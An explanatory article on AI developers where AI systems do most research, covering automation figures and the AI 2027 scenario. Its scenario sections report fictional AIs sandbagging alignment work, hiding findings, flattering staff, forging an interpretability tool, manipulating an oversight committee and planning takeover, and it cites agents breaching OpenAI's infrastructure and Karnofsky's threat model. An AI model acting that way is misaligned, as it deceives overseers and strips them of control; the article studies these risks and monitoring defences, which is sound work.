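# The remaining human staff of a heavily automated AI developer

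## How an AI company comes to have few people and many AI researchers

At a heavily automated AI developer, AI systems do most of the research and engineering that produces the next AI systems. The company's human layer is the employees who still direct, review or approve that work, and it is thin when they are few relative to the amount of work. According to AI companies' own published figures, no developer had reached this point by late 2026, though Anthropic and OpenAI both report moving towards it. The prospect worries people who study AI risk because the systems doing the work might come to pursue goals that nobody intended. The human layer would then be most of what kept those systems from taking control of the company's computers, money and future models.

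### How companies build models, and what agents do

A large language model starts as a network that learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing, a stage called pretraining. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for good answers and completed tasks. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the model learns in this stage, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

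Much other work surrounds those two stages. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a task list modelled on the US government's catalogue of occupations, divides the work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing experiments and systems, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides it more coarsely into engineering, which covers code, infrastructure and the oversight of training, and research, which covers choosing experiments, interpreting results and deciding what to try next.

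Agents now take part in all of this. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing code and running experiments. In one case Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, the company's model, some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, where a person would normally have needed two or three days.

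Agents have also run a research project from start to finish. Anthropic gave a group of them an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Progress was measured as the share closed of the gap between what the weak supervisor could do alone and what the strong model could do after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000 of computing. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

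Work of this kind depends on internal deployment, which is the use of an AI system inside the company that made it, whether or not the public can use it. Employees often get a model first. Anthropic's charts, for example, mark internal access to its Mythos Preview model separately from the later release. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described extensive use of its most capable models for its own research and engineering. Internal agents therefore work on the code, data and tests that shape their successors. It would be recursive self-improvement if AI systems came to design and train more capable successors by themselves. Anthropic writes that it has not reached that point.

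A misaligned system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Developers can reward what a model does in training, but they cannot set its goals directly, and a model that has learned to earn high scores may behave differently when circumstances change. Agents can also do harm without a grand plan. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down its training service after finding that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

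### Where automation stands

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, or accepted into its shared codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, when the company previewed its coding agent. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Both figures measure the volume of code, so routine tests count as much as changes to how a model learns, and neither shows who decided that the code should be written. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. Thomas Kwa (2026), of the independent evaluator METR, calculated that under standard economic assumptions it still implies that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's effective output, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

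Another Anthropic figure comes closer to the division of authority. For August 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* put the share of research and development work "led" by Claude at 26%. The word has a technical sense, which goes back to the scale from 0 to 5 on which Epoch AI rates the automation of each task:

| Rating | What the AI does | What the person does |
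|---|---|---|
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Makes the calls and joins the pieces |
| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects course and approves |
| 5, autonomous | Completes the task end to end | Little or nothing |

A task that Claude leads thus begins with a human request and ends with a human approval. The 26% does not measure how much thought went into the approval or what share of research directions Claude chose, and Epoch AI concedes that such ratings are quite subjective. In the trade press, Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explained the worry about AI "leading" as a worry that it would make more consequential decisions, such as where research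 should go. That is a reasonable fear about the future, but it goes further than the definition of "leading" used here.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. Before June, the agents' total running time was below the human total. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at public prices, while the heaviest-using tenth each used more than $7,000. Running time measures effort rather than output, since an agent can spend a day on something a good engineer would finish in an hour.

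OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's phases and found that very little of it was high-level planning. This is consistent with the company's statement that its staff still set priorities, choose which ideas and findings to pursue, and make the final decision on whether to scale up, stop or release a system. But it is weak evidence, because OpenAI measured output in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. A one-sentence decision can end a project that took thousands of lines to build, so planning would be a small share of tokens whoever did it. Better evidence of human steering is that people intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

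The nearest equivalent figure for Google is older. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI generated 50% of the company's new code in early 2026. The figure covers the whole company, and most of Google's engineers do not build AI models, so it is a poor guide to Google's AI research.

None of these is a share of decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the planning decisions (what to do) and Claude made most of the execution decisions (how to do it). The sessions came from users in general, not Anthropic's research staff, but they show how an AI system can write nearly all of a program while a person decides what it is for. A person who approves every change may also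 be deciding very little, if the options, the evidence and the recommendation all come from the system that did the work.

Outside checks are limited. METR spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). METR attributed much of the gain to AI itself. The range around that estimate is wide, roughly 1.3 to 3 times (summarized in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot retrace the reasoning. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy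 research centre at Georgetown University, complains more generally that public knowledge of this subject depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary company disclosures.

### Why copies scale and staff do not

Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the machines that trained the model can later run many copies. The trained model is a file of numbers, and every set of chips that loads the file can run another AI worker with the same skills.

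The number of copies a company could run can be estimated by dividing the computing used for training by the computing each copy needs. Suppose training takes about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and one copy needs about 10¹⁴ operations per second to work at a person's pace. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so a copy uses about 3 × 10²¹ operations in a year. The computing used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. Different assumptions change this estimate by large factors, but the company does not have to recruit or teach each copy individually.

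A company has to recruit human researchers one at a time and wait while they learn its systems, and each then works perhaps eight or ten hours a day. Hiring more people also adds meetings and management. A company that wants more research done will therefore tend to add copies of its AI researchers instead, and its human staff can become small relative to the amount of research even if it lays no one off.

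Copies of an AI researcher compete for chips with the experiments they run, and OpenAI names computing power as one of the constraints on its progress. Human researchers have different histories and loyalties, but copies of one model share any faults it acquired in training, so a hundred thousand of them may all have the same hidden flaw.

### Three meanings of "few people"

Talk of an AI company with hardly any people in it runs together three situations, which can occur separately.

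A company can have few staff in absolute numbers. Anthropic expects firms of 100 people to do work that once took 1,000, and imagines them later matching organisations of 10,000 or 100,000. A company that small has few people to deceive or win over, and few who could notice something wrong or refuse to cooperate.

Elsewhere the staff may be large but still small relative to the amount of AI work, so human attention runs short. At OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, a person who did nothing but review could spend about two and a half hours on each agent-workday. If a company had 300 employees and 300,000 agents running around the clock, each employee would be responsible for 3,000 agent-workdays every day, with under ten seconds to review each. Hiring another 300 people would raise that to about nineteen seconds.

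The last situation is a company with many staff, few of whom have control over its AI systems. It might employ thousands in sales, law, support and product work, while only a few dozen people have access to the newest internal model, see its results and can halt a training run. Its headcount would look reassuring from outside, but secrecy or a reorganisation could shrink the group with control further even as total employment rose.

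The first description does not fit the developers of 2026, which employ thousands of people. The second has begun to apply, with single-digit ratios at OpenAI. The published figures are averages across research staff and do not show who holds which powers, so they give no basis for judging the third.

### From a population of copies to a single company

Part of the worry began with a 2022 argument by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, that AI could defeat humanity without being much cleverer than people. Karnofsky started from estimates of the computing power needed to train and to run a system about as capable as a human remote worker. Dividing the first by the second, as above, implies that whoever trained the first such system could run several hundred million copies for a year, more than a thousand times the workforce of Google. If those copies shared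 a goal hostile to people and coordinated, they could win through numbers and resources alone. Karnofsky assumed the hostile goal and considered only what would follow from it.

Karnofsky argued that switching off the servers might not stop the copies, because they might first secure other machines that people couldn't shut down, for instance by recruiting human allies. They might also exploit security holes in the developer's systems, so that its staff saw agents working hard on profitable projects while the agents used the servers for something else.

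That second route requires neither an army nor an escape, and later analyses start from it. The blog post *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that people could lose oversight of the research process, and that AI systems could sabotage alignment experiments or poison the training of later models. *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast written as a story, describes such a sequence at a fictional company. The developers take the danger seriously too. Kaplan writes that, given the uncertainties about alignment, recursive self-improvement without human oversight must be avoided, and OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to reach the fully automated stage safely. Fortune (2026) reports both this fear and the hope that automated researchers might find the methods that keep AI systems faithful to human intentions. Even then, someone would have to be able to tell whether the methods work.

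The worry is that a heavily automated AI developer would end up with human staff who have the formal right to direct and stop its AI systems but lack the knowledge, time or practical power to use that right. Misaligned systems could then take control by steering the company through employees who approve what they cannot check, without having to fight the company or break out of it. A company with more people who understood the work and could refuse to go along would be much harder to capture.

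## The human employees of OpenBrain in the AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) imagines, month by month, how misaligned AI could take control of OpenBrain, a fictional American AI developer, through the company's own staff. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher, and the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, is a non-profit that makes forecasts about AI. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo and his colleagues meant it as a forecast, though they admitted that much of it was guesswork and that events might run up to five times slower or faster.

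OpenBrain never lays off most of its human staff, but they become a small part of its workforce because the number of AI workers grows much faster. OpenBrain also keeps its newest models secret from all but a small group of employees.

### From managers to spectators

In January 2027, OpenBrain's model Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments. In research taste, the judgment about which questions, experiments and results are worth pursuing, it only matches a scientist at OpenBrain's 25th percentile. Every researcher therefore becomes the manager of a team of AIs. Only the model's immediate team, the company's leaders and security staff, and a few dozen government officials, including Chinese spies within these groups, know everything the model can do.

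In March a new model, Agent-3, takes over coding. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which together do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. The engineers keep their jobs because someone has to manage the copies, and because research taste has been hard to train. Research decisions take a long time to prove right or wrong, and there are fewer examples to learn from. The copies make algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods rather than more computing power, only four times as fast, because experiments still need chips and each extra coder adds less than the last.

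| 2027 | AI workforce | Algorithmic progress, compared with no AI | The staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Teams of Agent-2 | 3 times | Each researcher manages a team |
| March | 200,000 copies of Agent-3 | 4 times | Engineers manage copies; researchers supply taste |
| June | 250,000 copies of Agent-3 | 10 times | Most have nothing useful to add |
| September | 300,000 copies of Agent-4, at about 50 times human speed | 50 times | They can barely follow the work |

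By April, people need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in one day. OpenBrain uses Agent-2 to help supervise Agent-3, which saves human time but means that a weaker model is judging a stronger one.

By June most of the people at OpenBrain "can't usefully contribute anymore". Some don't realise this and hold their AI teams back by micromanaging them, while others sit and watch the performance figures climb. The best researchers still help with taste and planning, but when they propose an idea, the AIs often reply at once with a report that they tested it in depth three weeks ago and it looked unpromising. These researchers take shifts around the clock, and every morning they wake to another week of progress. They are wearing themselves out because they know these are the last months their work will matter.

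Even so, removing all the humans in June would slow research by 50%. Progress is ten times as fast as it would be without AI, so the AIs alone would make it about five times as fast. The staff are still valuable to the research, but they are already struggling as supervisors because they spend most of their time trying to keep up with what the AIs have produced.

Over the same months, staff increasingly defer to AI systems, accepting an AI's output or advice in place of their own judgment. OpenBrain begins to consult Agent-3 on allocating resources and handling the government. People are sceptical at first, but become less so as its short-term recommendations turn out well. That track record only covers decisions whose results show up quickly, so it is little evidence that Agent-3's long-term strategy can be trusted. Agent-3 has learned to be honest where its answers could be checked in training,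 and elsewhere it tends to tell people what they want to hear.

Agent-4 arrives in September. A single copy is better at AI research than any human, and for the copies working together, about a year passes every week. AI 2027 compares the human staff to a company's board of directors, which can dismiss the chief executive but depends on the executive for most of what it knows. Employees in the inner circle now say "Agent-4 thinks that" to refer to the whole collective, as they might speak of a department.

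### The memo, the leak and the vote

By then, OpenBrain has lost some of the people most likely to object. In May its contract with the US Department of Defense began to require security clearances for anyone working on its models. The company sidelined or fired some non-Americans, some people with suspect political views, and some AI safety sympathisers, the last because it feared they might become whistleblowers. Because so much of the work was automated, losing them did little harm to the project.

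By the autumn, about ten people in the inner circle have at least a year's experience researching how to align superhuman systems. AI 2027 bases this number on real AI companies, which it estimates had between zero and a few dozen such researchers in 2025. It doesn't attribute the small number to the dismissals.

Agent-4 is misaligned. It intends to make its successor loyal to itself instead of to OpenBrain, and it deliberately does poor work on the research most likely to expose it. Agent-3 notices that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their results on some alignment tasks, which suggests that the copies had been holding back. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also repeatedly flag thoughts of deception and takeover, although such probes give false alarms. The human alignment researchers set out their concerns in an internal memo, and the safety team asks leadership to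 shelve Agent-4 and bring back Agent-3. The leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. Agent-4 also runs the company's cybersecurity and much of its daily operation.

In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*. After a public backlash, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The White House also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, but backs off after intense protests by employees. The staff evidently still have some power when they act together, but the effort to stop Agent-4 is left to a handful of researchers.

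Those researchers tell the committee that the whole project depends on Agent-4 and that continuing to trust it carries a serious risk of AI takeover. Less worried colleagues reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would sacrifice America's lead. The chief executive feigns neutrality and suggests a compromise, in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and monitoring while work goes on at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using it.

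AI 2027 has two endings, which split at this vote. In the second, the same committee votes 6–4 to slow down because of public pressure and its members' own fear. Two members changing sides would reverse the result. The leak forces a vote in both endings, but it doesn't determine the outcome.

### The race ending

After voting to continue, OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 a little and edits the Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The warning signs disappear, and the leaders persuade themselves that the danger is gone. The alignment researchers keep looking for it. Many copies of Agent-3 can write their experiments for them, but the researchers can't trust Agent-3 to tell a good solution from one that only looks good, so their own judgment limits how fast they can work. When they ask Agent-4 to explain its research, it pretends the work is too complicated for humans and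 gives needlessly confusing answers. Some of the work really is too complicated, which makes the excuse hard to challenge. The researchers write more urgent memos, which the company also ignores.

In November Agent-4 produces Agent-5, whose goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 can read the company's email and internal messages. It ensures that the committee sees no evidence that would make it slow down, and plenty that makes it trust Agent-5 more. OpenBrain leaves most of the monitoring to the outdated Agent-2, because Agent-3 and Agent-4 cost more to run than Agent-5. People can still read all the code, but they can't understand it.

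Kokotajlo and colleagues do not rely on irresistible persuasion here, and they are not sure that even a superintelligence could talk a typical person into anything. In their telling, "Agent-5 does ordinary corporate politics and ordinary lobbying", and does it extremely well. The committee is easy to persuade because it decided months ago that things were probably fine, nothing bad has happened since, and its members are busy worrying about China, voters and jobs. Kokotajlo and colleagues say the story would make sense even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist.

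That is hard to reconcile with another detail in AI 2027. Agent-5 also builds a fake tool for reading a model's thoughts, which gives correct results in every test and then falsely reports that the thoughts are harmless. A typical lobbyist could not forge technical evidence of that quality, and the forgery works only because nobody on the staff can tell that the tool is fake. The takeover therefore depends at least as much on the gap in understanding between Agent-5 and the staff as on Agent-5's skill at office politics.

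By mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, but "authorities almost always accept its recommendations". Employees and outsiders who remain suspicious sound like conspiracy theorists, and many of them mellow after long conversations with it. A year later leaders and managers still go to work, but their roles are a charade. In 2030 the AI that has replaced Agent-5 kills almost everyone with biological weapons. AI 2027 puts the last plausible chance of human control at December 2027, when people could probably still have shut the AI down.

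### The slowdown ending

The other ending shows how humans might regain control. OpenBrain first locks the shared memory of the Agent-4 copies. The copies then have to message each other in English, and weaker models that the staff trust more can read every message. The copies can no longer coordinate easily, and many have to invent new lies to cover old ones. The alignment team collects these lies and uses them to train a lie detector.

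OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which increases its expertise in the field about fivefold and reduces groupthink. The enlarged team isolates saved versions of Agent-4 from one week earlier, two weeks earlier and so on, and asks each the same questions about its past research. They all give the excuse that the work is too complicated for humans. But the researchers have the expertise to press for details, and the copies contradict one another. The team learns that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to read a neural network's internal reasoning and was hiding this from the staff. OpenBrain finally shuts it down and restarts older models.

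The company then accepts a less capable model, Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. It speeds up research about 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. Safer-1 is misaligned too, but the staff can see how, and hundreds more alignment researchers join to experiment on it. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is readable and aligned. Any change to the Spec now needs the approval of the full committee, and every member can inspect the logs of the others' model use.

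In this version, people regain control because they have enough experts and time to question the AI, and because their leaders are willing to give up some speed. They also depend on a lucky assumption in the scenario, that Agent-4's hidden discoveries are difficult but "not completely beyond human understanding". Without it, the questioning would have failed. The government also makes up for the delay by shutting down rival American projects and selling most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's supply from 20% to 50%. The staff still need Agent-4's help to train Safer-1, since people working alone could no longer keep up.

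Their recovered control doesn't last. In April 2028 almost a million copies of Safer-4 are doing research at 40 times human speed, and the alignment researchers again can't follow it. OpenBrain has a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use, but AIs wrote most of it and most of the tests behind it. Some staff beg for more time and don't get it. The technical staff stare at their screens while the AIs tutor them, much as their counterparts did in June 2027. This ending turns out well because Safer-4 is aligned, but the staff would have had no way of knowing in time if it were not.

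Kokotajlo and colleagues say that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation. According to Axios, in *First look* (2026), the group recommended in July 2026 delaying superintelligence until 2040, forcing AI companies to be more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries.

### Argued steps and assumed steps

AI 2027 argues for some parts of the story at length. Separate forecasts support the pace at which the AIs improve. Agent-4 stays in its datacentre because someone would probably notice an escape, whereas if it behaves well OpenBrain will let it design the next model. AI 2027 attributes Agent-4's misalignment to training that mostly rewards success at tasks and, outside a narrow range, can't distinguish honest claims from claims that only look honest. It concedes that there is no consensus on what goals such training would produce, and offers a guess.

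Other steps in the scenario are assumptions, and some greatly affect the staff. From Agent-3 onwards, OpenBrain's models think in long strings of numbers instead of words, so people can no longer follow their reasoning by reading it. AI 2027 says its authors knew of no leading company whose best models worked this way in 2025. It accepts that if the first AIs to automate research still reason in mostly honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story will be "importantly different and more optimistic". A more optimistic assumption is that OpenBrain catches Agent-4, since AI 2027 considers it very plausible that a real company never would. The scenario also assumes that China is only slightly behind, which gives OpenBrain's leaders their reason for refusing to stop at nearly every turn.

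Some critics object that a plot with so many steps is bound to be wrong somewhere. In Asterisk's interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo largely granted this. He agreed that a fully told story is far less likely to be true than a few specific claims, but defended writing one anyway. The objection applies most to the later plot, which includes robot factories and a secret treaty between AIs. The part about the staff depends on fewer assumptions. People have to fall behind the work, the warning signs have to be ambiguous, and leaders have to fear a rival more than they fear their own AI.

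### Disputes over the dates

Most of the detailed criticism has been about timing. A blogger called titotal argued that the forecasting model behind the scenario had neither a strong theoretical basis nor validation against data, that many curves would fit the same history, and that the authors gave too much weight to ever-faster growth. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines* accepts part of this. Titotal and another critic had found outright errors, and the authors paid each of them $500. The corrections and improvements moved one author's median date for a superhuman coder, an AI better and cheaper than the best human engineer at every coding task, from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of reaching it by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

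The authors did not give up on fast growth, and said they should have given it more weight. They defended the scenario by comparing it to a war game about an invasion of Taiwan, which can prepare people for a conflict even though it can't predict its course. That is a fair defence of telling the story, but it doesn't support the year in the title. They have since pointed out that 2027 was their most likely year when they published, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

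Other critics disputed more than the scenario's arithmetic. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicted that none of its "sci-fi Hollywood stuff" would come true. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Gary Marcus claimed that Kokotajlo himself had come to believe that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people in all areas, probably wouldn't arrive this decade.

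Lifland and Kokotajlo's (2026) grading of their own scenario at first gave sceptics some support. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put measurable progress at about 65% of the predicted pace in February, a figure they raised to 75% in July. Revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, but the speed-up of AI research by AI was behind. The blog Second Thoughts objected that this speed-up was only 17% of what was predicted, and that the more favourable overall figure relied on measures such as test scores and datacentre construction. One of the authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's prediction. Revenue is a poor proxy for the research speed-up, which is the measure that matters for OpenBrain's staff because it is what leaves them unable to keep up.

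Forecasts then began to move earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported only slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

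On November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making overall AI progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the world five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster in the group, had given this less than a 4% chance. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The scenario placed that milestone in August 2027.

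The update depends mainly on METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that METR calculated from test scores that progress there had become 1.9 times as fast, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which gives the 1.7 in the forecast. Both inputs are uncertain. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, METR's multiplier ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and at 1.1 there would be almost no speed-up for AI to explain.

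Lifland and colleagues define the superhuman AI researcher milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and keep its AIs than have the world's best human researchers and no AIs. A company could pass that point while its human staff were still useful. In the June 2027 scene, losing its staff would halve OpenBrain's speed, but it would still move about five times as fast as it would with its staff but no AI.

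### OpenBrain and real staff in December 2026

In the scenario's January 2027 scene, every researcher manages a team of AIs. OpenAI looked similar by late 2026, when its agents were already working more hours than its researchers. It did not resemble the June 2027 scene, because its staff still set priorities and often stepped in.

In AI 2027, the evidence against Agent-4 is subtle, and OpenBrain's leaders keep it running. In a real case, OpenAI temporarily stopped its training service in July 2026, but it had found an actual break-in by its agents, which is much easier to act on than a suspicious pattern in test results.

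Real AI employees have dissented more openly than those in AI 2027, where the safety team's worries stay inside the company until someone leaks a memo. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that employees of four competing developers jointly asked the US government to help build a plan for slowing AI down. OpenBrain's ten alignment researchers have no such allies at rival companies, and their leaders can always answer that a rival would not wait.

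## Which work the humans keep

A job at a heavily automated AI developer may stay with a person for two reasons. People may still do it better than AI, as OpenBrain's researchers did while they had better research taste than the models. Or a law, board decision or company rule may require a person to do it.

Jobs that people hold through skill end differently from jobs that exist because a rule requires a human. People lose the first kind when the models improve, and tests can give some warning of that. A required job can last long after the person has stopped being any good at it, leaving the company with a human approver who catches very few mistakes. It can also end quickly, since a company can rewrite its own rules whenever it likes.

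### Seven jobs and why people hold them

People choose a company's goals partly because they are better at it than AI. Anthropic reports that Claude can take a vaguely stated problem and find its own method, but that large gaps remain in its judgment about which goals to pursue. OpenAI's newest model has a cruder version of this weakness. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. Models may well overcome this within a few years. But the goals also belong to the company's owners. Even if an AI could predict better than the chief executive which products will sell, the owners would still have to decide how much risk to accept for profit, and people can keep making that decision for as long as they insist on it.

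People keep the job of judging research directions because of their skill at it. Researchers have compared people with AI on several parts of this job, and the results conflict.

Dividing computing power takes both forecasting and office politics. Anthropic's employees now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue, and many of these ideas and tools need chips. An AI that was good at predicting the results of experiments could rank the requests, so people may lose the forecasting part around the time they lose their lead in research judgment. Teams with rival claims, such as safety research and the next product, also need someone with authority to make a decision they will accept. This is a weak reason for humans to keep the work, because leaders could adopt an AI's ranking every quarter without ever formally giving up the decision.

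Reviewing results still takes human skill, but people's lead is shrinking. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they are merged. The company calculated that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs that its engineers missed and that caused past incidents on claude.ai. People look stronger at interpreting experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which compared AI models with human researchers, found that the best people first measured how much a result varied from run to run, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. Developers could probably train a model to repeat experiments, so this advantage is a poor basis for a lasting human role.

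People keep the job of approving training runs and releases mainly because companies require it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 2024 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which would let AI systems copy or improve themselves only if people expressly agree and take part. The paper also points out that a person must approve work "led" by Claude but need not understand it. Better models can't make an approval requirement obsolete, so it could last indefinitely. Its value depends on whether the approver can find a good reason to refuse when there is one.

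AI is taking over much of the digital work in security. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of one project, and defenders now struggle to patch them fast enough. But guarding the datacentre and replacing failed chips are physical jobs, so people will keep them until there are capable robots. Anthropic thinks such robots might follow quickly once AI can improve itself, though a company could still insist on human guards.

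Humans keep the job of answering to boards, courts and governments almost entirely because a person is required to do it. An AI can draft the board paper or the testimony, but a court needs a person it can question and punish. Some laws also require that person to know the subject. Bodkin and colleagues give the examples of nuclear operators, drug manufacturers and those who answer for a company's accounts. This job could outlast all the others, and it may need the least skill of any where the law requires only a named person.

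### Evidence on research judgment

Anthropic tested its models on one small part of research judgment, the choice of what to do next. It found 129 moments when a researcher took a detour in real sessions from January to March 2026, in which its researchers investigated open-ended problems with Claude. It showed various models only the work up to that moment and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

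The researchers had chosen badly at all of those moments, so the test favoured the models. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If that figure holds for Mythos Preview, researchers would have to choose badly in more than two thirds of all decisions before the judge preferred the model's suggestions more than half the time overall. The result supports using Claude for a second opinion when a researcher is stuck, but it doesn't show that Claude could run the investigation alone.

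Jaffe and Sherburn tested something closer to a whole project. In each of TasteVal's eight tasks, participants try to get the highest possible score on a fixed problem, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. They only design experiments and interpret the results. Every participant uses the same separate coding agent, which runs the experiments on a single H100, a chip used to train AI, for up to 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and the best attempt became the human standard.

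The main measure is how much computing a participant needs to reach a given score. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 averaged a multiplier of 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The range of uncertainty is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were so few tasks. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months, so the models have recently improved mostly at reaching a good answer sooner.

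TasteVal does not test judgment about which problems are worth solving. It also drew out little originality, since none of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component, and neither did any of the experts'. The models did worse when they had to work out for themselves what counted as progress, which Jaffe and Sherburn tested by hiding the scoring method on four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts never attempted the harder version. Still, real research rarely comes with a reliable score, so the ordinary TasteVal result probably overstates how well the models would do at it.

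*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between research proposals before anyone had run an experiment. An AI model wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimated that other researchers would prefer the higher-scoring proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points either way, so it may have done little better than guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of agents.

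The human lead in TASTE is real but fragile. Before discussion, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion and a filter for strong confidence raised this to 68%. Some disagreements arose only because one person had misread a proposal. A company with very few safety researchers would have fewer people to catch such mistakes.

The results of TasteVal and TASTE differ partly because the two studies defined a right answer differently. In TasteVal, a computer measured the result, and participants could learn from each experiment before designing the next. TASTE gave no feedback and treated researchers' opinions as the right answer, so a model marked wrong for disagreeing with them may sometimes have been right about the research.

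The results suggest that AI will overtake people first where a computer can score the work. This includes much of the research that makes models more powerful, called capability research, because a computer can measure whether a new training method lowers the error. Safety research more often depends on questions without a score, such as whether a model is being deceptive or what risks a future system will pose. Chan and colleagues warn that safety research may be harder to speed up for this reason.

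Capability and safety research overlap, however. One of TasteVal's topics was alignment, and the agents that nearly closed the gap in Anthropic's supervision project were doing safety research with a clear score. Choosing which large capability project to pursue also lacks a quick score. The worry is that a company could automate most of its capability research while its safety research still depended on human judgment, and the safety researchers would then fall further behind every month.

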